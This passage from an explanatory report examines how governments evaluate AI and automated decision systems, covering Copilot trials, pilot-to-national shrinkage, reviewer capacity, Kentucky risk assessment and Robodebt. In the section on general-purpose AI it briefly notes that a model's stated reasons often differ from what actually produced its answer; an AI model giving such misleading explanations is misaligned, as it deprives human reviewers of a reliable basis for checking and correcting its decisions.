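In 2011 Kentucky passed a law that required a risk assessment in every bail decision. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, used data on more than a million criminal cases to study how judges' decisions changed. In the first months, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points (The Intercept, 2020). The rise was larger among people the tool rated low or moderate risk.

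By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the 13-point increase had disappeared. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges "were going back to their prior ways". An evaluation that covered only the first months would have missed this decline.

The total number of people released before trial rose only slightly, even at first. Many of those released without bail would presumably have paid it and been released anyway. Missed court dates and crime before trial also increased while the reform lasted.

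The law applied to the whole state, so Kentucky had no group of judges working without the assessments, and something else may explain part of the rise or the decline. But Ashley Spalding of the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy also noticed judges overriding the tool, which fits Stevenson's explanation.

Kentucky's judges came to rely on the tool less, whereas careless reviewers rely on AI more. An agency that keeps people in charge can't assume that it will avoid either problem, or that the two will offset each other. Kentucky is evidence against assuming that staff will keep using a tool's advice as they did in the first few months. It isn't evidence that an AI that decides alone would get worse with time, because there would be no judges to stop following its advice.

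### Trials of office AI

Governments have published more about AI that helps officials with emails and documents than about AI that decides cases. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covers a trial of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for programs such as Word and Outlook, in 12 UK government organisations. Two of these organisations published their own evaluations: *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), from the Department for Work and Pensions, the UK's welfare department, and *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), from the Department for Business and Trade. The table also includes the French assistant described in the first section.

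| Trial | Length | Who took part | How they measured time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, cross-government | 3 months | 20,000 staff, with no comparison group | Users' own estimates in a survey near the end | 26 minutes saved a day |
| UK welfare department | 6 months | 3,549 volunteers and nominees, compared with staff who had no licence | Survey answers in the fifth and sixth months | 19 minutes saved a day after adjustments, 10 before |
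| UK trade department | 3 months | 1,000 staff, about 70% volunteers and 30% chosen at random | Users' diaries for one week, plus timed tasks with 11 people | From 1.3 hours saved per report or briefing drafted to 0.6 hours lost per scheduling task |
| France | 10 months | Not reported | Not reported | 12% less time on writing, 16% less on summarising |

The 26 minutes is an average from the 7,115 people who answered the survey. They chose a range of minutes, and GDS used the middle of each range, counting anything over an hour as 60 minutes. That cap may have made the average too low. But people who used Copilot were more likely to answer. In the usage data, about 20% of licence holders hadn't touched Copilot in the previous 30 days, while only 2% of survey respondents said they didn't use it at all. If everyone who didn't answer had saved nothing, the average would have been about 9 minutes.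 This is surely too pessimistic, but it shows how much the average depends on the people who didn't answer.

The Department for Work and Pensions tried harder to find out what would have happened without Copilot, by surveying 2,535 staff who didn't have it. Users spent about 10 minutes less on routine tasks than non-users. Adjusting for grade, age and type of job barely changed the gap, but adjusting for interest in AI raised it to 19 minutes. The department suggests that people keen on AI may spend longer on these tasks anyway, which would hide some of the benefit.

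This explanation is plausible, but the department asked people about their initial interest only after they had used Copilot for months, so their answers may reflect how much they had come to like it. The 19-minute figure is also hard to interpret. It matches the average of separate estimates for eight tasks, which range from 9 minutes for meeting notes to 26 for searching for information. Those estimates add up to 155 minutes a day, yet only 30% of users said Copilot saved them more than an hour.

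The trade department checked people's estimates most carefully. If someone never used what Copilot produced, or did a task only because they had Copilot, the evaluators counted the time as lost. This reduced the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours per task to 0.6, and turned a saving of 1.5 hours on generating images into a loss of half an hour.

The evaluators then timed a few people doing the same tasks with and without Copilot. Those with Copilot summarised reports in under 13 minutes, compared with almost 42 for the others, and were more accurate. On data analysis in Excel, where the diaries had shown a saving, Copilot users took about four and a half minutes longer and made more mistakes. They finished a PowerPoint task almost eight minutes sooner but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, while the others scored 5. With only two or three people in each group, some of these differences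 may be due to individual skill. The results are still a reason to doubt people's own estimates of time saved, particularly when nobody has marked the finished work.

### Whether the savings lasted

The usage figures show signs of a novelty effect. In the Department for Business and Trade, 50% of licence holders used Copilot on 8 October, early in the trial, but the average for working days was 30%. Across the 12 organisations, the share of staff using Copilot fell from its peak by 10% in Outlook and 5% in Word.

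Use can fall without benefits falling. In the trade department, the share of people who used Copilot at least once a week peaked at 68% in mid-October and was still 67% in the third week of November. People may have stopped trying it on everything and kept it for what it did well. Anyone who stopped using it for scheduling, where it added about 35 minutes per task, would have saved more time overall.

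Some users were still learning. Interviewees in the trade department tended to use Copilot more as the trial went on, even if they had been sceptical, and one wished they had used it "from the day dot". Welfare staff said they learned by trial and error how to phrase their requests. GDS concluded from users' comments that the gains might grow as people became more familiar with the tool.

None of the three UK evaluations measured time saved both early and late in the trial, so they can't show whether novelty or learning had the larger effect. They also don't show whether staff became less careful about checking outputs. Some trade department staff said they might not review an output thoroughly if they weren't going to share it, but the evaluators asked about checking at only one stage. Novelty had longer to wear off over France's ten months, but The Straits Times gives only overall savings,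 which could hide a rise or a fall.

Results from volunteers are harder to apply to other staff. The trade department chose about 300 of its participants at random, and the evaluators found no significant difference in satisfaction between them and the volunteers. However, only about 54 of the 300 (18%) returned a usable diary, compared with about 35% of the volunteers. Staff with no interest in Copilot were probably the least likely to keep a diary about it for a week.

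### From minutes to posts

The UK government's *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks*, a press release from June 2025, compared the 26 minutes saved each day to "giving 1,130 people a full year back". The arithmetic is correct, since 26 minutes a day adds up to about 13 working days a year, and 13 days for each of 20,000 people makes 260,000 days, or 1,130 working years of 230 days. According to the press release's notes, the figures are self-reported and averaged across all 20,000 participants, though only just over a third of that number answered the survey.

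The press release suggested using this time for "higher-value tasks" rather than closing 1,130 posts, and staff seem to have done roughly that. In the Department for Work and Pensions, 89% of users who saved time said they put it into other work, and around 60% used some of it to improve the quality of their work or to plan ahead. In the trade department, some people went to training sessions or took a lunchtime walk. Colleagues without Copilot hadn't noticed any improvement in productivity, and the evaluators found no robust evidence of one, though measuring productivity wasn't one of their main aims.

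The invented agency can use its own records to check how many posts a time saving would let it close. If each of its 500 caseworkers saved 26 minutes of a seven-and-a-half-hour day, the total would equal the working time of about 29 people. The agency could close 29 posts without creating a backlog only if each remaining caseworker decided about 849 claims a year instead of 800. If caseworkers with the AI adviser decide only 816, the agency can close about ten posts.

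The rest of the saved time may have gone into phoning claimants or writing clearer letters. This may help claimants, but the agency can't count that time as a payroll saving. It should also check that errors haven't risen, since caseworkers can easily reach 849 claims by reading each file less carefully.

The Copilot results give little idea of how much time caseworkers would save. The welfare department gave licences only to central office staff, not to frontline staff such as those in jobcentres. Someone who spends the day on emails and briefings may save far more time than someone who spends it interviewing claimants.

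### Finding out whether an effect will last

A trial's average result doesn't show whether the effect grew or faded. If an AI adviser saves caseworkers an average of eight minutes per claim over twelve weeks, the saving may have been steady, fallen from twelve minutes to four, or risen from four to twelve. The agency should plot results by week to see which happened, and extend the trial if the saving is still changing at the end.

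Weekly plots work well for time but badly for rare errors. The pilot gives the AI about 417 claims a week, so with a true error rate of 4%, the observed rate in any one week could easily be between 2% and 6%. Comparing the first four weeks with the last four is better, but would reliably detect only a change of about two percentage points or more. A rise in the AI's wrongful refusals from 4% to 5% during the pilot would probably go unnoticed, even though it would mean 4,000 more people wrongly refused each year.

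Staff should start on different dates. Suppose a draw assigns half of them to start in week 1 and the other half in week 9. If in week 12 the early starters save four minutes per claim and the late starters save eleven, the benefit probably fades with use. If both groups save only four minutes, the claims may have become harder. The comparison isn't perfect, because late starters may also have picked up tips from colleagues, but staggering the start adds almost no burden when there aren't enough licences for everyone at first.

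The people who start later also serve as a comparison group while they wait. For a longer trial, the agency needs some staff to keep working without the AI until the end. Otherwise, if results get worse, it can't tell whether the AI's benefit is fading or something else is responsible, such as a bad winter.

Routine records are usually better than surveys because they cover the period before the trial and include people who wouldn't answer a questionnaire. The welfare department had no measurements from before its staff got Copilot, and it lists this as a main limitation. *Understanding the evaluations role in measuring the impact of AI interventions* (Chivite-Matthews, Rossi and colleagues, 2025), from the trade department, recommends tracking key figures before, during and after an AI project. For the agency, these could include claims decided per caseworker, days to a decision, and decisions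 changed on appeal. Surveys are still useful for finding out why a figure changed.

The trial should include staff who didn't volunteer, and the agency should count the results of everyone who was offered the AI, including those who never opened it. Suppose 60% of caseworkers use it and save ten minutes per claim, while the rest ignore it. The average saving across all caseworkers is six minutes per claim, so a manager who plans on ten will cut too many posts.

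To find out whether reviewers are getting careless, the agency can plant mistakes in their queue at the start of the trial and again near the end. With 100 planted mistakes each time, it would probably detect a drop of about 20 percentage points in the share they catch.

### Nineteen months instead of twelve weeks

An agency should test the AI through one full cycle of the work, then wait until it knows the outcomes of the last cases before it closes posts. For benefits, the cycle is usually a year. Rates might change in April, students might claim in summer, and self-employed people might send in new accounts in January. The agency's 12-week trial covers less than a quarter of that year.

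Suppose claimants have one month to appeal and an appeal takes another six months to decide. The agency would then need twelve months of claims, plus seven more months to learn the outcome of appeals against the last refusals, for a total of 19 months. In a 12-week pilot, the AI might wrongly refuse 200 people, and the pilot would end before any appeals were decided.

A longer trial doesn't have to include more cases. If the agency spread its 5,000 AI decisions over a year, it would need only about 96 a week. The sample would represent the whole year much better, but it would have too few cases in any one month to measure that month's error rate precisely.

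But a longer trial costs more and further delays the payroll savings. In the earlier example, a perfect one-year trial was worth waiting for if the chance that the AI was unsound was above 15%. If the trial's cost rises in proportion to its length, the threshold for a 19-month trial is about 22%. An agency with strong evidence from elsewhere might reasonably run a shorter trial, but it should say what evidence it is using in place of the missing months.

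The agency could get some answers sooner by running the AI on stored claims from the whole of last year, as they first arrived, and having staff reinvestigate a random sample of refusals. This might show within weeks that the AI can't read January's self-employed accounts. The test wouldn't show how claimants respond to the AI's letters, whether the AI can handle this year's rules, or how well reviewers check in the eleventh month.

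Other decisions need trials of different lengths. A police force testing AI on its non-emergency line also needs about a year, because calls differ on New Year's Eve and summer evenings, though most complaints might arrive within weeks. A ministry that only wants to buy an office assistant, and can cancel the contract, could stop the trial once the weekly savings level off. Three months might have been enough for the Copilot trial if someone had measured the savings every few weeks.

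The vendor will probably replace the model at least once in 19 months. The Department for Work and Pensions warns that its findings may not apply to later versions of Copilot. The agency can keep the old version until the trial ends, if the vendor allows it, or test each new one on the stored claims before switching. Such a test can show within days whether the new version makes more mistakes, but not whether reviewers will catch them. If a new version makes fewer mistakes but explains its refusals more convincingly, reviewers may miss a larger share of them. The agency should therefore measure the reviewers' catch rate again after every major change.

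## Why results shrink from pilot sites to the whole service

Even a year-long trial can mislead an agency about offices that took no part in it. In 2019 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) tested a statistical model that scores housing benefit claims by how likely the award is to need changing. Staff in 16 councils reviewed claims that the model rated high or medium risk. According to DWP's *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative re-launch* (2020), 64% of the high-risk reviews led to a changed award, compared with 22% of the medium-risk ones. DWP then began paying councils nationally to review the highest-scoring claims.

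National use brought much weaker results. DWP's *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative for the financial year ending March 2024* (2023) reports that 34% of 88,800 reviews changed an award between October 2020 and March 2021, and 37% of 177,000 did so the following year. The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) reverses those two percentages and adds 37% for 2022–23. About 112,000 of the 177,000 reviews found nothing to change, compared with about 64,000 if the pilot's rate had held.

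The model used no machine learning and only selected claims for council staff to review, whereas Australia's Robodebt scheme raised debts automatically. The Guardian reports that every pound spent on reviews in 2021–22 saved £2.71. If savings are proportional to the share of awards changed, the pilot's 64% would have saved about £4.70 per pound, and the share could have fallen to about 14% before the reviews cost more than they saved. Going national was therefore still justified, even though the results fell far short of the pilot's. An agency that closes posts because its AI beat staff by half a percentage point has no comparable room for results to fall.

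The £2.71 excludes the burden on people whose awards were correct. Big Brother Watch, the campaign group that obtained the figures, calls the reviews intrusive and the checks pointless in *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024). "Pointless" is too strong, since nobody can know before a review whether it will find anything. But DWP had justified the programme with a pilot in which most reviews did find something.

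A programme can have a lower success rate than expected and still save more than forecast, because savings also depend on the size of each error. *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* covers a later DWP programme, Targeted Case Review, whose reviewers found 20% of claims incorrect in 2024–25, compared with the 24% DWP had expected. Estimated savings over the three years to 2024–25 were still 11% above forecast.

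### What could explain the fall

Chance is unlikely to explain the fall in the housing benefit results. Even if the 16 councils had reviewed only 100 high-risk claims, the 95% confidence interval around 64% would run from about 55% to 73%.

The pandemic is a more plausible explanation for the gap. Many councils moved staff to other work and restricted face-to-face meetings, and *Housing Benefit Debt Recovery statistics* shows that the overpayments they identified fell from £599m to £380m in 2020–21. But the share of reviews that changed an award was still only 37% in 2022–23, after most restrictions had ended. The pandemic may have lowered the first results, but it can't easily explain why the gap stayed the same afterwards.

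The 16 councils may have been unusually good at finding changes. Participation was voluntary at first, which provides some indirect evidence on this. DWP's *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative for financial year ending March 2023* (2022) counts 267 councils in the first year and 239 in the second. From the third year, DWP expected every council to take part. If keen councils found many more changes than reluctant ones, the share should have dropped then, but it didn't. The original 16 could still have been unusual in some way.

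A lower cut-off score could explain the whole fall, even if no one did their work less well. DWP marks the 400,000 claims with the highest scores. As people moved off housing benefit, there were fewer claims to choose from, so marking 400,000 meant including claims with lower scores. If 36% of the claims reviewed nationally resembled the pilot's high-risk group and 64% resembled its medium-risk group, 37% of reviews would change an award. Testing this explanation would require the scores from both the pilot and the later reviews.

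The mix of cases may have mattered as well. DWP's *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative*, a set of answers to councils' questions, explains that claims from people in supported accommodation are two to three times as likely to end, so they rank higher on the list. Councils replied that they already tracked these tenants closely. The model predicts that an award will change but does not factor in whether the council reviewed it last month, so staff who followed the list could spend their time on changes they had already recorded.

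The definition of success is also odd, because a review counts as successful if the council ends a claim when the claimant doesn't answer its questions. Most pilot councils sent their questions by post. They may have ended many claims because of unanswered letters, and councils may have been more reluctant to do this during the pandemic. If so, part of the 64% came from people not replying to letters. This is speculation, but DWP could check it by counting those claims separately.

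The published figures therefore make chance and the pandemic poor explanations on their own, but leave the others open. DWP could narrow these down by checking what share of awards the original 16 councils changed in national use. If it was still 64%, the sites were unusual. If it fell to 37%, as in the other councils, the likelier causes are the cut-off, the definitions and the passage of time. An agency running a pilot should plan this comparison from the start.

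The model now matters much less. Under DWP's *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy initiative for the financial year ending March 2027* (2026), councils no longer have to follow the order of the scores, and DWP funds them to review almost every standard pension-age claim.

### Favourable places, teams and reports

Agencies tend to choose pilot offices with a keen manager, working computers and few vacancies. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) examines how far such choices can distort a forecast. The American company Opower sent households letters that compared their energy use with their neighbours', and utilities tested the letters in 111 randomised trials covering 8.6 million households. When Allcott used detailed data from the first ten sites to predict savings at the next 101, the predictions were substantially too high.

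The first utilities to join tended to serve environmentally minded areas, where people responded more. Utilities also began with the heaviest energy users, who responded more than customers added later. A trial could therefore be accurate for its own households and still poorly predict results in the rest of the country.

The same could happen to the invented benefits agency. Suppose its AI wrongly refuses 3% of claims with typed documents and 7% of those with handwritten ones. If 90% of claims in the pilot offices are typed, the AI wrongly refuses 3.4% there, which beats the caseworkers' 4%. If only 60% are typed nationally, the same AI wrongly refuses 4.6% across the whole service.

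The agency can correct for the share of handwritten claims because it can count them. But Allcott's predictions were too high even though they accounted for many household characteristics. It is safer to draw the pilot offices at random from the full list, then add a few of the most difficult ones.

Results can also shrink because a different organisation takes over. In *Experimental Evidence on Scaling Up Education Reforms in Kenya* (2018), Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues describe a trial in which schools received an extra teacher on a fixed-term contract. An international charity ran the scheme in some schools and the Kenyan government in others, chosen at random. Pupils' test scores rose significantly where the charity was in charge and not at all where the government was, although the contracts were identical. Differences between the teachers were too small to explain this. Bold and colleagues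 point to delays and to political and bureaucratic opposition, including from people who stood to lose from the reform.

Software may keep its results at scale better than a teaching contract does, since every office gets the same program, but staff still have to scan the documents, update the rules each April and notice when a data feed breaks. If the supplier's engineers do this work during the pilot and an overstretched IT department does it afterwards, the pilot's results will partly reflect the engineers' work as well as the AI's. The people who will run the national service should run the pilot, with the budget they will have later.

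Ministers who rely on other governments' successes can also expect too much, because disappointing trials often go unpublished. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared two sets of trials of "nudges", small changes, such as a reworded letter, that encourage people to do something. In trials from academic journals, nudges raised the share of people who responded by an average of 8.7 percentage points. In the complete records of two American government units, covering 126 trials and 23 million people, the average was 1.4 points.

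DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication, made worse by small trials, accounts for about 70% of the difference. Most of the rest comes from differences in the nudges. The smaller effect is still useful, particularly for something as cheap as a letter, but a department that had budgeted for 8.7 points would have greatly overestimated the benefit.

Suppose 20 agencies each run the 5,000-claim pilot with an AI that is exactly as good as staff. By luck alone, the AI in the best pilot will typically appear to cut wrongful refusals from 4% to about 3.3%. If only that agency issues a press release, the AI will look better than staff. A public register of every pilot, with entries made before the results are known, would let other agencies see the other 19.

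### Arrests in Minneapolis and cameras in Rialto

American police forces have twice widely adopted an idea after a promising first trial, and larger or later trials then gave much weaker results. Neither idea involved AI. In Minneapolis in the early 1980s, a random draw decided whether officers called to minor domestic assaults arrested the suspect, advised the couple, or ordered the suspect to leave for eight hours. Sherman and Berk analysed 314 cases in *The Specific Deterrent Effects of Arrest for Domestic Assault* (1984). Within six months, police had recorded new violence by 10% of those arrested, 19% of those in the advice group and 24% of those sent away.

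Many police departments soon encouraged arrest in such cases, and several states began to require it, although Sherman and Berk had advised against requiring it every time. Researchers then repeated the experiment in Omaha, Charlotte, Milwaukee, Colorado Springs and the Miami area. Results varied from city to city, and some analyses found that arrest was followed by more violence in the longer term. In Milwaukee, arrest seemed to deter suspects who had jobs but to make violence more likely among those who didn't.

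*The Effects of Arrest on Intimate Partner Violence* (Maxwell, Garner and Fagan, 2001) pooled the five later experiments and found that arrest reduced repeat violence, but only modestly. The Minneapolis experiment therefore got the direction right but greatly overstated the size of the effect. If the Milwaukee pattern is real, the same policy could protect victims in a city with plenty of jobs but endanger some in a city with few. A police force that tests AI on its non-emergency line could find a similar difference between a university town and a port.

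Police body-worn cameras are a similar case. In 2012 the police in Rialto, California, began a year-long trial that randomly chose the shifts on which officers wore cameras. Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland (2015), in *The Effect of Police Body-Worn Cameras on Use of Force and Citizens' Complaints Against the Police*, report that officers used force 8 times on shifts with cameras and 17 times on shifts without. Complaints fell from 28 in the year before the trial to three during it. Farrar was the city's police chief, so the trial had highly committed management.

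There were also only 25 incidents. If cameras made no difference, chance alone would split them at least this unevenly about one time in nine. The same officers worked shifts with and without cameras, so the cameras may also have changed how officers behaved on the shifts without them, which would make the comparison understate the effect.

A later, far larger trial in Washington, DC covered 2,224 officers and found no statistically significant effect on the use of force or on complaints (Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, 2019, *A Randomized Control Trial Evaluating the Effects of Police Body-Worn Cameras*). The city's police department had already gone through years of reform, so there may have been less for cameras to improve. Officers without cameras also worked alongside colleagues who wore them, which could have made any effect look smaller.

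The Rialto and Washington results could both be correct, because cameras might work in a small force with an enthusiastic chief and do little in a large one that has already changed. That would be almost as discouraging for a minister deciding on a national programme as a false result in Rialto. A second trial in a force as unlike the first as possible would be more useful than doubling the size of the first trial.

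### More cases than reviewers can read

Results can shrink even when the new offices are just like the pilot offices, because a safeguard that works for a few hundred cases may not work for thousands. In Srivastava's invented organisation, staff can review 600 cases a day, so they can read all 300 in the pilot and catch 85% of the unsafe actions.

At the planned 1,644 cases a day, the same staff can read only 36% of them, so they catch only 31% of unsafe actions when the organisation needs 75%. Expected losses are about $828,000 a year, above the $300,000 limit. The pilot did not reveal this problem because, at 300 cases a day, losses would have stayed within the limit even with no review.

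The organisation could stop expanding at about 920 cases a day or pay for 1,451 daily reviews. Requiring approval for every action wouldn't solve the problem, because the queue would grow by 1,044 unread cases a day. Software could also check every case and pass the doubtful ones to staff. Of the designs Srivastava compares, this one produces the most value at full volume, about $2 million a year, but its expected losses are 11% over the limit. Capping it at 1,400 cases a day brings losses under the limit and still yields about $1.7 million.

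The numbers in this example are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any review team that doesn't grow with the work. In the benefits agency's pilot, caseworkers checked every refusal and caught two thirds of the AI's mistakes, so only 2% of claims ended in a wrongful refusal. Suppose the agency then uses the AI across the whole service and keeps 50 caseworkers as reviewers. If checking a refusal takes as long as deciding a claim, they can check 40,000 refusals a year. If the AI refuses a quarter of all claims, it will issue 100,000 refusals a year, leaving 60,000 unchecked.

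The reviewers would then catch about 27% of the AI's 24,000 mistakes, leaving 17,600 people wrongly refused. That is more than twice the 8,000 expected from the pilot, and more than the 16,000 whom caseworkers wrongly refused before the agency had AI. The forecast also depends on reviewers with a long queue reading as carefully as they did in the pilot. Before expanding the system, the agency can test this by giving a few reviewers, for a month, the workload each would have after the national rollout, with planted mistakes among the cases.

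Under Srivastava's framework, an agency should approve an AI for a stated scope, which covers its authority, the human checks, any limits, the number of cases, the setting and the people affected. The agency may use evidence from a small number of cases to support a larger number, but only if it writes down why the evidence should still apply, tests that assumption and goes no further than six times the pilot's volume. It may never use that evidence to justify giving the AI more authority or weakening the human checks.

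An AI could therefore pass the test for general use when it recommends refunds but still be limited to shadow mode when it issues them on its own, because success as an adviser doesn't count towards permission to act. Good enough shadow results can help justify a live pilot in which people approve each action, but not general use.

Taken literally, "never" goes a little too far. If a supervised pilot keeps the AI's original decisions, those records help estimate how often it would be wrong alone. They can't show how claimants would respond to an AI working alone, or what else would go wrong without a person to notice that a form has changed. Srivastava's rule and the limit of six times are both policy choices that nobody has tested in the field, but the rule is a sensible default. An agency that wants to skip a level should have to explain which missing evidence it can do without.

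### When the public uses AI too

A pilot tests a system on the existing flow of claims. Once the system is used nationally, claimants, advisers and companies have a reason to adapt to it, and AI has made adapting much easier. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, considered 2,288 services in 12 countries. They found 84 cases in which officials or another reputable source linked a change in demand to the public's use of AI.

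In 87% of the cases, AI helped people produce sophisticated legal text cheaply. The number of requests rose in 60% of the cases, and requests became longer or more complex in 90%. Some German social courts, which hear benefit disputes, largely attribute a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims. Some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages.

Schmitz and colleagues don't claim to show that AI caused these surges, and some began before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. The strain so far has been moderate. They expect the greatest risk in services that pay well but have complicated applications, as many benefits do, because the effort of applying used to keep people away.

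*The New Pro Se* (2026) examines how AI changes the text of complaints that people without lawyers file in US federal courts. Among complaints that didn't use a standard form, those flagged as AI-written had a median density of legal citations 51% higher than complaints from before AI. On standard forms, the flagged complaints had a lower density than earlier ones. This is only one measure, but it fits Schmitz and colleagues' view that structured forms could make surges less likely and less severe.

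If claims to the benefits agency rose by 55%, it would have to decide 620,000 a year. An AI that still wrongly refused 4% would refuse 24,800 people wrongly instead of 16,000. The error rate might not stay at 4%, because the pilot's claims would have been shorter and written by the claimants themselves. Fraud can also change. In Brazil, people have applied for disability benefit with AI-generated medical certificates, which a pilot based on older claims would not have included.

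A surge in claims is also one of the best reasons to automate. The agency's 500 caseworkers can decide only 400,000 claims, which would leave 220,000 people waiting, while the AI could probably handle the extra claims at little cost. In a quarter of the 84 cases, governments responded with AI tools of their own, though mostly for a single step such as sorting comments. Fees and in-person appointments work faster, but they deter poor and vulnerable people the most.

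The agency can prepare for this during the pilot. It could take several hundred old claims whose correct decisions it knows, have a language model rewrite them as long legal letters, and see whether its own AI still reaches the same decisions. It should also plan for the AI failing during a surge, because with only 50 caseworkers left, there would be nobody to decide 580,000 claims a year.

### Whether findings carry over from one task to another

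The energy letters, contract teachers and police cameras did roughly the same job everywhere, but today's AI can do different jobs in different offices. Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that this undermines the usual way of building up evidence. They focus on general-purpose AI, meaning systems built on large language models, which staff can use for almost any task by writing an instruction.

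A purpose-built system, such as one that predicts reoffending, does a single task. Its developers had to define a correct answer to train it, so they can count its errors and compare them across groups. When another police force uses the system for the same task, the earlier findings are at least relevant. A language model that summarises witness statements has no such fixed standard. A summary may leave out the most important threat even if every sentence in it is true.

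Relins and Birks conclude that findings about one use of AI generalise poorly to other uses. The British trade department's Copilot trial is consistent with this, though its timed tests were small. People using Copilot summarised reports faster and more accurately than people working without it, but analysed data more slowly and less accurately.

They also doubt that human review can fill the gap. To find a mistake in a fluent analysis, a reviewer may have to work out the right analysis first, which uses up the time the AI was supposed to save. The AI's own explanation may not help, since research shows that a model's stated reasons often differ from what produced its answer. Limiting AI to low-stakes work is also harder than it sounds, because a routine incident summary becomes high-stakes when a supervisor relies on it to decide whether a child is at risk.

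Relins and Birks therefore want police to prefer purpose-built tools where practical, and to pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers have evaluation methods and findings for specific policing tasks. An independent regulator would judge when the evidence was sufficient. Relins and Birks insist that the evidence come first because a force that has paid for a system, promised savings from it and come to depend on it will find it hard to give up.

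They reply to the objection that all AI is uncertain and that police have always managed the uncertainty with procedures. They point out that a face-matching system has a known error rate and a record of how it fails, and they argue that researchers don't yet have the methods to establish either for a language model used in police work.

A general-purpose model can do a task with a narrow, checkable result. If the AI has to approve or refuse a claim, or choose one of four priorities for a call, an agency can mark its decisions right or wrong, as it would for a purpose-built system. This is the best answer to Relins and Birks, who say that a system built on a general-purpose model remains general-purpose however narrowly it is packaged. Their point matters for predicting what kinds of mistakes the system might make, but an agency can still count those mistakes.

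Free text is harder to mark, but it can be done. Checking that a summary mentions every injury and weapon in a statement takes less time than writing the summary, and the force can measure quality by checking a random sample. Officers' own summaries have no agreed standard either. The force needs to know whether the AI leaves out more than officers do, and a panel that doesn't know who wrote each summary can judge that.

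The proposed pause would also prevent forces from collecting the evidence that Relins and Birks say each deployment has to generate under operational conditions, if no force may use the technology. Shadow mode solves much of this problem because the AI can work on real calls without affecting anyone. Pausing only live use while shadow trials continue would address most of their worries and harm the public less than a complete halt. Forces could then allow live use one task at a time, starting where mistakes are easy to notice and correct.

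The warning against applying evidence from one task to another still holds. Suppose a police force has shown that its AI can safely close reports of lost bicycles. Extending it to harassment reports might take only a new paragraph of instructions and an afternoon's work, with the same supplier, software and staff. But the force would have almost no evidence that the AI can recognise a stalker's fifth "accidental" meeting with a victim, so it should run a new pilot before letting the AI close any harassment reports.

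## Replacements that failed or were reversed

In 2016 Australia's welfare department began running a debt-collection process nationally with hardly any staff, though its trial had used staff on the phone. Michigan, Indiana and Canada also removed staff from public services before they knew whether their new systems could handle the work. None of the four systems resembled today's AI. Auditors, judges and commissions of inquiry later determined what officials had known and when.

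### Robodebt in Australia

Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian scheme to recover welfare overpayments. The Department of Human Services had compared people's declared incomes with tax records since 2004. The acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government, reported in *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) that these comparisons produced about 300,000 mismatches a year, of which staff investigated the worst 20,000 or so.

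A compliance officer would ask the person for payslips and, if those weren't enough, use legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. Officers could estimate fortnightly income from an annual total only after trying "every possible means" of finding the real figures.

Robodebt made this last resort routine. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office had only a total for each job. If people didn't supply fortnightly figures, the computer spread the total evenly over the period of employment. Suppose a casual worker is employed by a shop all year, earns A$26,000 in the first six months, and gets no shifts in the next six, when she claims benefits. Averaging assigns her A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits, even if she declared all her income correctly.

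The department had already tested averaging in 2014. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) states that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff calculated by hand. This was the right kind of test because it compared the automated method with staff, and the results should have stopped the project, even though some of the differences may have been small and averaging can also make a debt too low. A government lawyer also advised that year that averaging might not be consistent with the law.

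The 2015 pilot measured how often the method produced a debt, not how often the debt was correct, so a method that wrongly assigned everyone a debt would have scored 100%. The pilot covered 1,000 people in its first stage and 1,600 in its second, and staff discussed the figures by phone with those who called. Of these reviews, 69.6% led to a debt, which averaged A$2,546.

The department also noted that only about 2% of people appealed, below the normal rate. Of the first eight appeals it decided, seven changed the result, mostly because of slight miscalculations. Eight appeals are too few to estimate an error rate, but they were a good reason to reinvestigate a random sample of the debts nobody had challenged.

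Glenn writes that the pilot came before the government approved the scheme, but other official dates contradict this. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) says a cabinet committee approved it on 25 March 2015. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) says the pilot began in April. The department's report on the pilot is dated 25 August, and by then staff had started on 100,000 national cases.

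Staff still handled those 100,000 cases by hand, although they no longer asked employers for records. The online system began with 1,000 cases in July 2016 and became fully automatic in September. The department expected 783,000 reviews in 2016–17, about 39 times as many as it used to do in a year. It wanted to pursue cases that staff had never had time for, so the scheme removed people from individual decisions but did not necessarily cut their jobs.

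Glenn says the project team overlooked two differences between the manual and automated phases. Everyone who responded in the manual phase had spoken to an officer, who could listen to their explanation and enter the right figures. The 100,000 cases were also generally higher-risk, so a larger share of the remaining cases might involve no debt.

Until 20 January 2017, the letters didn't include the compliance team's phone number. One woman in Glenn's report, a student with several casual jobs, received a demand for A$4,386.09. An officer then reassessed her case by hand and reduced the debt to A$507.55.

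### Why Robodebt took so long to stop

By Christmas 2016 the department was sending out more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the Australian legal magazine LSJ, and newspapers were reporting the distress they caused. The department paused the system in January 2017, made some improvements and restarted it. In March a tribunal found averaging unlawful. In July a barrister said the same at a legal conference. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* notes that the department's general counsel passed a summary of the barrister's remarks to the department's head.

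On 19 November 2019, the government stopped raising debts based solely on averaging, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman. This was 38 months after full automation and two months after the solicitor-general advised that parts of the method broke the law.

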